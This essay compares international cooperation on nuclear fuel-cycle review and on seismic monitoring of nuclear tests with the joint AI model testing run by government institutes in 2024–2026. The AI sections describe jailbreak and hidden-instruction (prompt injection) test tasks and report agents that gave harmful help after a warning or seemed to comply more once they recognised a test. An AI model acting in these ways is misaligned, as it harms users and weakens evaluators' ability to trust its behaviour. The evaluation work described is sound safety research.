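Critics could fairly say that governments left INFCE with the positions they had brought to it. The European Commission reported that the results had largely confirmed its policy of keeping reprocessing and breeders available. In Britain, Hansard (1980) records an MP asking whether INFCE had vindicated the country's stand on reprocessing. Hanrahan drafted a statement for American regulators to use against claims that the United States had endorsed reprocessing, and picked out the findings that supported Carter. An internal American assessment, the *INFCE Status Report* (1979), divided the expected conclusions into US "gains" and "losses". The losses included "grossly exaggerated" growth forecasts and a text that came close to treating all fuel cycles as equally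 risky.

Countries had volunteered to lead the working groups, and those with the largest stake in a technology often led the group that assessed it, which can't have helped. Britain and Japan, both committed to reprocessing, chaired the group on reprocessing. The Soviet Union, Belgium and Italy led the group on breeder reactors, and the United States helped lead the study of alternatives. These countries had much of the relevant expertise, so excluding them would have had drawbacks too. But every chair could accept a conclusion that the right fuel cycle depends on national circumstances.

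Nye replied that the Carter administration had never expected other countries to adopt its views on plutonium. It wanted foreign ministries and presidents' offices to take an interest in a subject they had left to atomic energy ministries, and it wanted to calm the anger its policy had caused. By that standard, he thought INFCE had succeeded. He was judging his own idea seven years later, against aims easier to meet than a change in policy. Still, the European Commission, which had opposed him on reprocessing, also credited INFCE with better understanding among experts and a "less emotional" debate. That is fairly good evidence that it lowered tension among allies.

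It didn't remove the causes of the tension. The Commission still feared that some governments would disrupt nuclear trade by acting alone. The White House's Policy Review Committee found in *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980) that most countries regarded the United States as an unreliable supplier. The committee also found that many governments had come to accept that plutonium fuel carried a weapons risk and that waste disposal did not require reprocessing. Yet Britain and France still wanted to reprocess, partly because they sold the service to other countries.

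The committee also saw no real progress in India, Pakistan or South Africa, all of which had taken part. During INFCE, American officials discovered that Pakistan was secretly trying to build an enrichment plant with equipment it had bought under false descriptions. INFCE had no inspectors, and its rules did not require participants to reveal such projects.

Over the following decades, cost probably did more than INFCE to hold back the plutonium economy. In *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, Keeny considers Carter's decision vindicated. According to a more critical essay on the PBS website, INFCE found no new answer, and high costs and fading political support delayed many breeder and reprocessing projects.

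The United States and China would probably insist on a similar rule that an AI campaign's findings bind nobody. Each could then quote whatever suited its own companies. This would be harder to do with test results than with forecasts, because other institutes could repeat a disputed test. Repeating tests would not settle a dispute over which ones to include, however. Findings on whether it is dangerous to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be especially contentious, since some developers depend on publishing their weights and others keep theirs secret. INFCE's experience is a reason not to let governments volunteer to lead the assessment of the approach their own industries prefer.

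Delay would also do more harm in AI than it did in nuclear energy. The United States, Canada, Australia and European governments treated some of their nuclear policies as interim until INFCE finished, though the US Congress passed stricter export rules without waiting. Nuclear power plants take many years to plan and build, so a two-year pause mattered less. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time, so a government that postponed regulation until a campaign ended would be making rules for models that had already been replaced.

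## Measuring nuclear tests together: seismology between rivals

INFCE's participants mostly compared estimates on paper. By then, seismologists from rival states had spent years working to measure nuclear explosions well enough for governments to rely on a treaty limiting them. The work began in 1958 and produced a permanent monitoring system only after 1996. For much of that time, the two sides disagreed about what their instruments showed.

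Public fear of fallout gave governments a reason to start measuring nuclear tests together. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man, and demands for a test ban grew. Any ban would need a way to catch cheating. Monitors can detect explosions in the air or the sea through sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. A bomb buried deeply enough sends out only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

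### Geneva, 1958

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, during the IGY. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team facing four delegations from the Soviet bloc. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government saw the conference as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists. The Americans wanted to find out whether anyone could police a treaty, and sent scientists with three fairly junior observers from the State Department.

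The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the American RAINIER test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT). They also had only one accepted way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should move up first, whereas in an earthquake the ground at some stations should move down first. Western delegates pointed out that somebody could reverse the reading at most stations by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, although every country in the IGY ran its own.

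The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers, which he thought could identify 90% of events at five kilotons. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan and agreed that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, as quoted in *Physics Today*. They disagreed about how to handle the remaining 10%. The West wanted to inspect every suspicious event on site, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

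The technical agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, judging by new explosions in Nevada, Penney's system would identify events only down to about 20 kilotons. Soviet delegates refused to consider the new data because the seismometers were not the type specified in Geneva. The Americans replied that their seismometers had performed better. Albert Latter, an American physicist, then calculated that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists asked why a country that wanted a ban was spending money on ways to evade it.

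The objection about seismometers was weak, but the Soviet side had some reason to be suspicious. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. A joint working group reviewed the new data in late 1959 but could not agree on a statement, so it attached separate Soviet, British and American ones to its report. Because there were so few explosions to study, each side could in good faith choose the assumptions that suited its government.

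American officials responded to the dispute by paying for better science. A panel under Lloyd Berkner, who had proposed the IGY, recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, which had been receiving around $0.7 million. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose records later helped geologists establish how the continents move. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. But no full ban followed. The 1963 treaty covered only the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and for the next three decades six countries together set off about one underground nuclear explosion a week.

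### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists continued to meet occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one such meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the Italian participants, describes how they won support for a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976. Soviet experts missed the first session but came to later ones. China took longer and was attending by March 1986.

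The conference asked the GSE to design a system for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events. The GSE divided the data into two levels, with Level I consisting of a few numbers for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, which every station would report routinely. Level II was mainly the recordings, which a station would send on request. At first, analysts read the numbers off paper and sent them by telex over the world's weather network. The GSE then tried the design in three large tests, using mostly natural earthquakes.

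| Test | Period | Took part | Data exchanged | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Level I | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | Levels I and II | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Third | 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000 | More than 50 countries, more than 200 facilities | Continuous data, later including non-seismic stations | Arlington, Virginia |

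The first test was mainly a trial of the communications. Coverage depended on which countries volunteered and which stations they offered, so it had large geographic gaps, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) acknowledges. As a result, some branches of the weather network that a real system would need went untested. A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986) calls the test very successful but records a dispute over the GSE's purpose. Some delegations thought its work should proceed in step with treaty negotiations, while others thought treaty requirements were outside its remit.

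The second test exposed more faults, which the GSE reported candidly to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). National centers sent about 65,000 signal readings over 42 days, and roughly a fifth arrived after the deadline. Analysts could not match more than half of the readings to any event, partly because many countries reported small local signals that nobody else detected. About half the stations were in or around Europe, so the final bulletins contained many European quarry blasts. Most bulletins came out a day or two after the seven-day target, and a few were more than two weeks late.

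The four data centers also disagreed. They followed common procedures and compared their lists daily, yet only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared on all four lists. Institutes testing an AI model could easily get a similar result. The seismologists could compare their event locations with those of established earthquake agencies, and they knew roughly where to expect large earthquakes, but AI testers have no independent catalogue of what a model can do.

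By 1991 the GSE had still not addressed how to use the pooled data to tell explosions from earthquakes, the question governments most wanted answered. Leaving it aside had probably made cooperation easier. Experts from both blocs could agree on when and where something had shaken the ground without accusing a government of testing a bomb.

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994. The GSE had decided on a third test the year before, partly to give the negotiators timely technical information (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug 1996, *Norway's NDC*). This time a single prototype center, with visiting staff from many countries, processed the data. The center was still running when governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty provided for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which the US National Science Foundation (1996) expected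 to detect explosions of about one kiloton and larger.

The prototype center's bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events. According to North and Stead, the treaty organization's own center in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000. It received the last of the prototype's software early in 2002. Ringdal (1996) gives the GSE much of the credit for seismology being better developed than the treaty's other three monitoring methods, which use underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactivity. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been the GSE's scientific secretary from its first meeting, but the transfer of working software and trained staff supports his view. The monitoring system has run ever since, although the treaty has never entered into force.

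### How geology made Soviet tests look too big

While the GSE worked on detecting nuclear tests, the American and Soviet governments argued about how large the tests were. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, and the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Western analysts could measure the seismic magnitude of a Soviet test from thousands of kilometres away, but had to convert that into a yield.

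Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which a rise of one unit means that the waves are ten times as large. For explosions at a given site it follows, on average, the relation

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site, and *b* is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote these values from earlier studies:

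Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Both apply to well-confined explosions in hard rock below the water table. The difference comes mostly from the deeper rock that the waves pass through. Waves lose more of their strength under Nevada, which is geologically active, than in the old, stable rock under Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh (1987) call the resulting discrepancy magnitude bias.

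Suppose that the Soviet Union explodes exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the most the treaty allows. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so distant stations should record

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08.

An analyst who uses the Nevada constants would then calculate

log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67,

which gives a yield of about 470 kilotons. A legal test appears to be more than three times the limit. With these constants, every Soviet explosion above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

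American government analysts did correct for geology, so their actual overestimates were smaller than this. Experts disagreed about how large the correction should be. The United States had published the yields of enough Nevada tests for anyone to work out the constants there, but Western seismologists had no comparable figures for Semipalatinsk. They had to infer the correction from indirect evidence, and officials could choose the expert whose estimate they preferred.

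The Soviet side had offered a clue decades earlier. In March 1960 its engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and Soviet delegates reported that the signal was as strong as that from a five-kiloton explosion under RAINIER conditions. Latter refused to believe the report because the delegates had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales think it was about right. Few details of the explosion came out until the 1990s, so Soviet secrecy helped prolong an error that later made the country appear to be cheating.

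Magnitude bias could also have made a treaty unequal. In 1960 both governments were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which the Americans took to mean about 20 kilotons. That magnitude turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk. Neither side knew that the limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union. A common scoring rule for AI models could be similarly unfair if testers developed it on one country's models.

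### A private agreement to install seismometers

An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), was the first to get foreign instruments near the Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side would allow three seismic stations around its main test site. American university researchers set up the first station on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*).

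The Communist Party leadership endorsed the agreement that same day. In its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the Central Committee told the propaganda department to place an interview in *Pravda* and show a station on television. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one American said they strongly suspected that Soviet motives weren't purely scientific, but thought the experiments were worth doing anyway. The resolution shows that the suspicion was correct, but the political motives don't make the measurements any worse.

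The three stations were 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site, according to *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the project (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018). The Soviet hosts gave the Americans geological and seismic data and let them choose the station locations, but kept them off the test site. At each station, workers drilled a hole up to 100 metres deep so that a seismometer could sit below much of the surface noise.

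At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. When the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing in February 1987, officials ordered the Americans to switch their equipment off for at least three days, as NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported. The stations therefore recorded background noise, mining blasts and distant earthquakes. Later that year the two teams added calibration explosions of 10 and 20 tons of chemical explosive.

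The American government was not welcoming either. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), it refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations unless they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method for measuring yields. The seismologists had to choose the sites without seeing them, using material from their American colleagues. NRDC was campaigning for a test ban and had an interest in making the government look obstructive, but the Russian history gives much the same account.

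The stations confirmed that seismic waves faded much less in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so at equal distances Soviet explosions should produce waves more than twice as large as American ones of the same yield. Amramina and Pilipenko admit that specialists on both sides already knew most of this. They think the project mattered because it showed politicians what seismology could do. Both were affiliated with the institute that ran the Soviet side, so they had some reason to overstate the project's importance, but their modesty about the science makes this claim more believable. American instruments had also operated for months near the most important Soviet test site, which few officials in Washington would have predicted.

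### Each side measures the other's bomb

The Reagan administration still thought distant seismometers were too inaccurate and wanted to measure yields at the test site. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the competing methods together. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, each side would explode one nuclear device at its own site, and specialists from both would measure the yield there. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces the idea to talks in Geneva that year, where weapons scientists were helping diplomats with the unratified 1974 treaty.

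CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable from the end nearest the explosion. Equipment at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times the echoes from the crushed end. If an echo takes *t* seconds to return and pulses travel along the cable at speed *v*, the length of cable still intact is

*L* = *vt* ÷ 2.

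IGY stations used the same arithmetic to find the height of the ionosphere. Repeating the measurement many times within a few thousandths of a second shows how fast the shock is moving. A larger explosion drives a faster shock at a given distance, so scientists can work out the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

The method does not depend on how waves fade over thousands of kilometres, but it puts foreign technicians and equipment next to a nuclear weapon. The technicians don't need to see inside the weapon's container, because the method measures only what happens in the rock. The explosion's electromagnetic pulse is harder to keep secret, since a nearby cable can pick it up and it may reveal how the weapon works. The host therefore has to be sure that the visitors' electronics record only the echoes, which required both sides to know in detail what the equipment did.

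The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists, technicians and observers present, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. That day the White House declared CORRTEX effective and "nonintrusive" and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The administration had promoted CORRTEX for years, so the declaration was advocacy as much as a finding. Many American seismologists objected that CORRTEX worked badly below about 75 kilotons, which would make it of little use for verifying a lower limit or a complete ban.

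The experiment did provide what seismologists had lacked, a Soviet explosion whose yield both governments had measured at the site. If distant stations record its magnitude, the missing constant is

*a* = *m* − *b* log *Y*.

A single explosion can't determine both *a* and *b*, and readings vary from one explosion to the next, but even one good data point narrows the range of defensible corrections. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, Soviet and American specialists who used these results both concluded that tests at Semipalatinsk had never exceeded 150 kilotons. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. It allowed on-site measurements and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country's network. The United States ratified the treaty later that year.

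### Why rivals could do this

The yield of a nuclear test is a single physical quantity that scientists can measure in more than one way. The shock wave beside the bomb and the seismic wave on another continent both depend on it, so scientists can check one measurement against the other. Two governments could dispute the constants used to calculate yield, but they agreed on what a kiloton was, whereas AI test scores have no such common unit.

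The treaties also determined what scientists had to measure. Under the 1974 limit, estimating a 150-kiloton test at 300 kilotons was a serious error, but being off by a few kilotons hardly mattered. Governments had reason to fund the work and let foreigners in because they could not get the treaty they wanted without it. The GSE had less of this incentive for most of its existence, when no one was negotiating a full ban, and it took 15 years to complete two trials. Once negotiations were about to begin, it set up a worldwide trial in less than two years.

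A distant seismometer reveals little beyond the time, place and approximate size of an explosion, so governments could share its readings without giving away weapon designs. CORRTEX carried more risk, and both sides accepted it only for large tests and under detailed rules. An AI evaluation is closer to CORRTEX because a tester may need access to the model, and the developer may learn the questions.

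Good measurements were still far from enough to secure a comprehensive test ban. Khrushchev at first rejected the 1958 meeting, saying that a ban was a political matter, and the next four decades largely proved him right. Seismologists could estimate how large an explosion might go undetected, but only governments could decide whether that risk was acceptable. Monitoring met the American standard of 1963 within a few years, yet the comprehensive treaty came almost three decades later, after the Cold War had ended.

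## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes, 2024–2026

The nearest thing to a research campaign on AI so far is a series of three joint testing exercises, in which several government institutes tested the same models under a shared plan. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran all three between October 2024 and July 2025. They worked faster than the test-ban seismologists, who took 15 years to complete two trials, but the AI exercises were far smaller. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test models together, rather than to find out how dangerous the models were.

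The United States launched the Network in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 and became its first chair, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) by NIST, the US standards agency. Nine countries, not including China, and the European Union founded the Network, and its membership has not changed since. The members agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods, interpreting results and sharing information. Around the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as fake images, not for joint tests.

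At the same time, the US government set up a taskforce, with experts from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to test models for abilities that matter to national security. The US thus handled its most sensitive tests nationally from the start.

### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model with published weights from the American company Meta, on three public benchmarks. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) reports their results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model initially scored 89.9% in the Singaporean institute's test, 94.8% in the British one and 96.4% in the American one. The scores differed even though the tests were nominally similar. All three institutes had started each prompt with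 eight worked examples and told the model to reason step by step.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which measures how much luck there is in the choice of questions, is

*s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 94.8% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, the same margin that the British institute published. Because the teams used the same questions, this sampling error should have affected all of them alike.

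The three institutes shared their code and logs and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, almost the same as the American score. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, possibly because Singapore and the United States had used the same eight worked examples and Britain had not.

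On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose. The American institute spent extra time on its prompt, gave detailed instructions and got 82.7, while Singapore got 77.5 and Britain, with basic instructions, 73.3. The score, called F1, combines two quantities:

*F* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and *R* is the share of the correct answer that the model gave. If the correct answer is "1957" and the model writes "during July 1957", then *P* is one third, *R* is 1 and *F* is only 0.5. An instruction to answer briefly could therefore raise the score of a model that knows no more than before.

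The pilot was a small interlaboratory comparison, a study in which several laboratories measure the same object to see how much their results differ. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were already too easy for leading models, but this hardly mattered for comparing results between laboratories. They concluded that they should settle and register their methods before testing. The American institute also ran the third benchmark alone, in 14 languages, and found that the model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. It had given the model worked examples only in English. Members thought that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

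### Safeguards in ten languages

The institutes did use native speakers for the second exercise, which the Network presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The institutes tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, work as well in other languages as in English. The full set had 699 prompts. Some concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime or non-violent crime, and others were jailbreaks, which are designed to get around safeguards. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including French, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili.

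Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and sent the responses to the other institutes, whose annotators marked each one as acceptable or unacceptable. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptability rates in other languages tended to be slightly lower than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English rate. The models were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

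The institutes also tested whether an AI model could grade the responses, since annotating thousands by hand is slow. A third model graded the same responses, and in six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin Chinese at 10.6%. The disagreements usually arose because the tested model had started with a warning and then given harmful help anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The automated judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it was detailed enough to encourage the test.

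Human annotators are not a perfect standard either. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had only a few reviewers. The right answer could also depend on the country. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, judged responses by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. Ionospheric stations had agreed rules for doubtful readings, but the correct reading did not depend on local law.

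Most results came from a single run in each language. Singapore had first run the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice, and considered the results consistent enough to rely on single runs. This gives some reassurance about the English and Japanese results, but less about those in Telugu or Farsi, in which the models more often produced gibberish.

Britain led a parallel strand on cybersecurity. According to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute ran Mistral Large ten times on each of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, in both English and Korean, producing 800 samples. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each, producing another 130,000 samples. Members from several countries, including the United States, then helped analyse the results.

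This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software before they started, and found that doing so saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. They also cautioned readers not to treat either strand as evidence that a model was unsafe or unfit for release. Vij and colleagues write that the results were "not the primary focus". They name the two models but do not say which one scored 85.1%.

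### Agents, and an absent member

The third exercise tested AI agents. Nine members took part, and the results came out in July 2025. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (2025) calls it the largest test that members had run. The United States did not take part, although the other institutes used a version of Cybench that its institute had written. By July 2025 that institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

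Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's data or money elsewhere. In a third group, the user made a request that was vague or that they didn't know was risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to commit fraud could not do any harm.

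The two agents did badly. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the better one passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. Their combined pass rate was about 40% in English, slightly higher than in most other languages, but this pattern did not hold for each model separately.

These low pass rates reflect incompetence and faulty test design as well as unsafe behaviour, so they can't show how much less safe agents are than chatbots. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, as did being unable to use the tools on the vague tasks. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. Some agents used GitHub's normal search syntax, which the simulated version of the code-sharing site did not support. Others identified the setting as artificial, which may have made them more likely to comply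 with a harmful request.

With 156 tasks, there is also a wide margin of error. For one agent that passes 40% in one language, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.077,

or nearly 8 percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues accordingly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

Automated judges were less reliable at marking agents than chat. One disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of tasks on average and the other on about 28%, and in one language the rate reached 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than people. A rate of 23% is about 36 of the 156 tasks. If the institutes had relied on automated marking alone, errors on that scale could easily have hidden any real difference between two languages.

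In the cybersecurity strand, the British, European and Australian institutes ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They agreed on a baseline, and then each changed different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. The stronger model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode but only about a tenth on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the models often ran Python from the command line instead.

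Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, affected only one of the models. AISI's summary and the full evaluation report differ on which one. The full report is more likely to be right because it gives the measurements. Among them, the average Intercode score of the model it identifies fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

Reading the transcripts revealed faults that did not show in the scores. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not download a file they needed, and both models failed all ten times. Intercode was a public benchmark that other testers could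 use unchanged, so the same mistakes may have lowered scores elsewhere.

The institutes found that doubling the token cap from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. By 2026 it no longer held, as AISI's later work showed that newer models could complete much longer tasks with a cap of 50 million. If the institutes had used the evidence of July 2025 to set a token budget for an eighteen-month campaign, they would have been badly underestimating new models before the campaign ended.

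### Who ran the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the published reports and coded what each institute did in each exercise. This gave them 29 records, three for each member except the United States, which has two. For seven of the records they could not establish a role, because the pilot report names only the three leaders. The remaining 22 divide as follows:

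| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led all or part | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya's role grew over time. Its staff annotated and analysed the Kiswahili responses in the multilingual test, and for the agent test they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute the means to carry one out on its own terms. They recommend that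 each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

National wealth doesn't explain the division, since Canada is rich and its role was close to Kenya's. Either country may have preferred to specialize in languages. Adan and colleagues say that documents can't show whether this is so, and that an undocumented run may still have happened. They also point out that the automated judges were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the scoring tools. For example, the tests covered Telugu and Hindi, but no Indian institute belonged to the Network. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this lack of control made the judges less reliable. Models and automated judges may also do worse in these languages because they had less text to learn from.

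Ten separate runs of the same prompts would have cost more than having one institute run everything, and might have added little about safeguards. But in the pilot, the three institutes discovered the error in Singapore's first score only because the other two had run the same test. Under the later arrangement, a similar fault in the lead institute's software could have affected every language. Australia and Japan partly guarded against this in the second exercise by rerunning the Mandarin Chinese and Japanese prompts. The arrangement is less suitable for governments that don't trust each other, because an institute that only marks responses must rely on someone else's account of which model produced them and how.

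Running models also takes staff, and some members had to look outside government for expertise. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five research groups that the department drew on for the multilingual exercise, including a university institute and a security company.

### Taking "safety" out of the name

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) explains that the new name reflected the Network's changing priorities and would help the science of measurement keep up with AI. The British minister for AI linked the work to public trust,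 which the government considers necessary for people to adopt the technology.

Outside observers mainly noticed that the network had dropped "safety" from its name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the decision as part of a wider trend. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" that year, and its American counterpart had dropped the word too. A consortium run by NIST did the same in 2026. According to The National (2026), NIST attributed this change to the consortium's wider goals, which include innovation and adoption, and to President Trump's AI action plan.

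NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim is unlikely to encourage China to join. CAISI missed the July exercise but had not withdrawn from the Network, since it hosted the San Diego meeting. Its capacity is less certain. In November 2026, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) described the American testing centre as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing reports.

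The Network's new name describes its work fairly well, because the members had been treating method as their main product since the pilot. But what they have published since the change is narrower than what they tested before it. In July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul, they presented their first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It deals mostly with automated tests of what models can do, using existing questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards, the subject of the second exercise, and gives only partial guidance on agents, the subject of the third. It also excludes propensity evaluations, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results.

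Within those limits the advice is sound, and much of it could have come from the exercises. Testers should start with small runs to catch bugs, keep full logs, record the exact model version and hosting service, and check automated judges against a sample of human marks. They should also split their questions into three sets: a few for exploration, 70 to 80% for trying out prompts and settings, and the last 20 to 30% for the published score. Otherwise they may choose prompts that happen to suit the questions they report on.

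With a small test, however, this division leaves few questions for the final score. GPQA-Diamond, the science test of 198 questions, would have only about 40 to 59. With 50 questions and a model that gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and testers with few questions may reasonably depart from them. The Network wrote the guide only as guidance for outside evaluators, and it does not commit the ten institutes to using one protocol.

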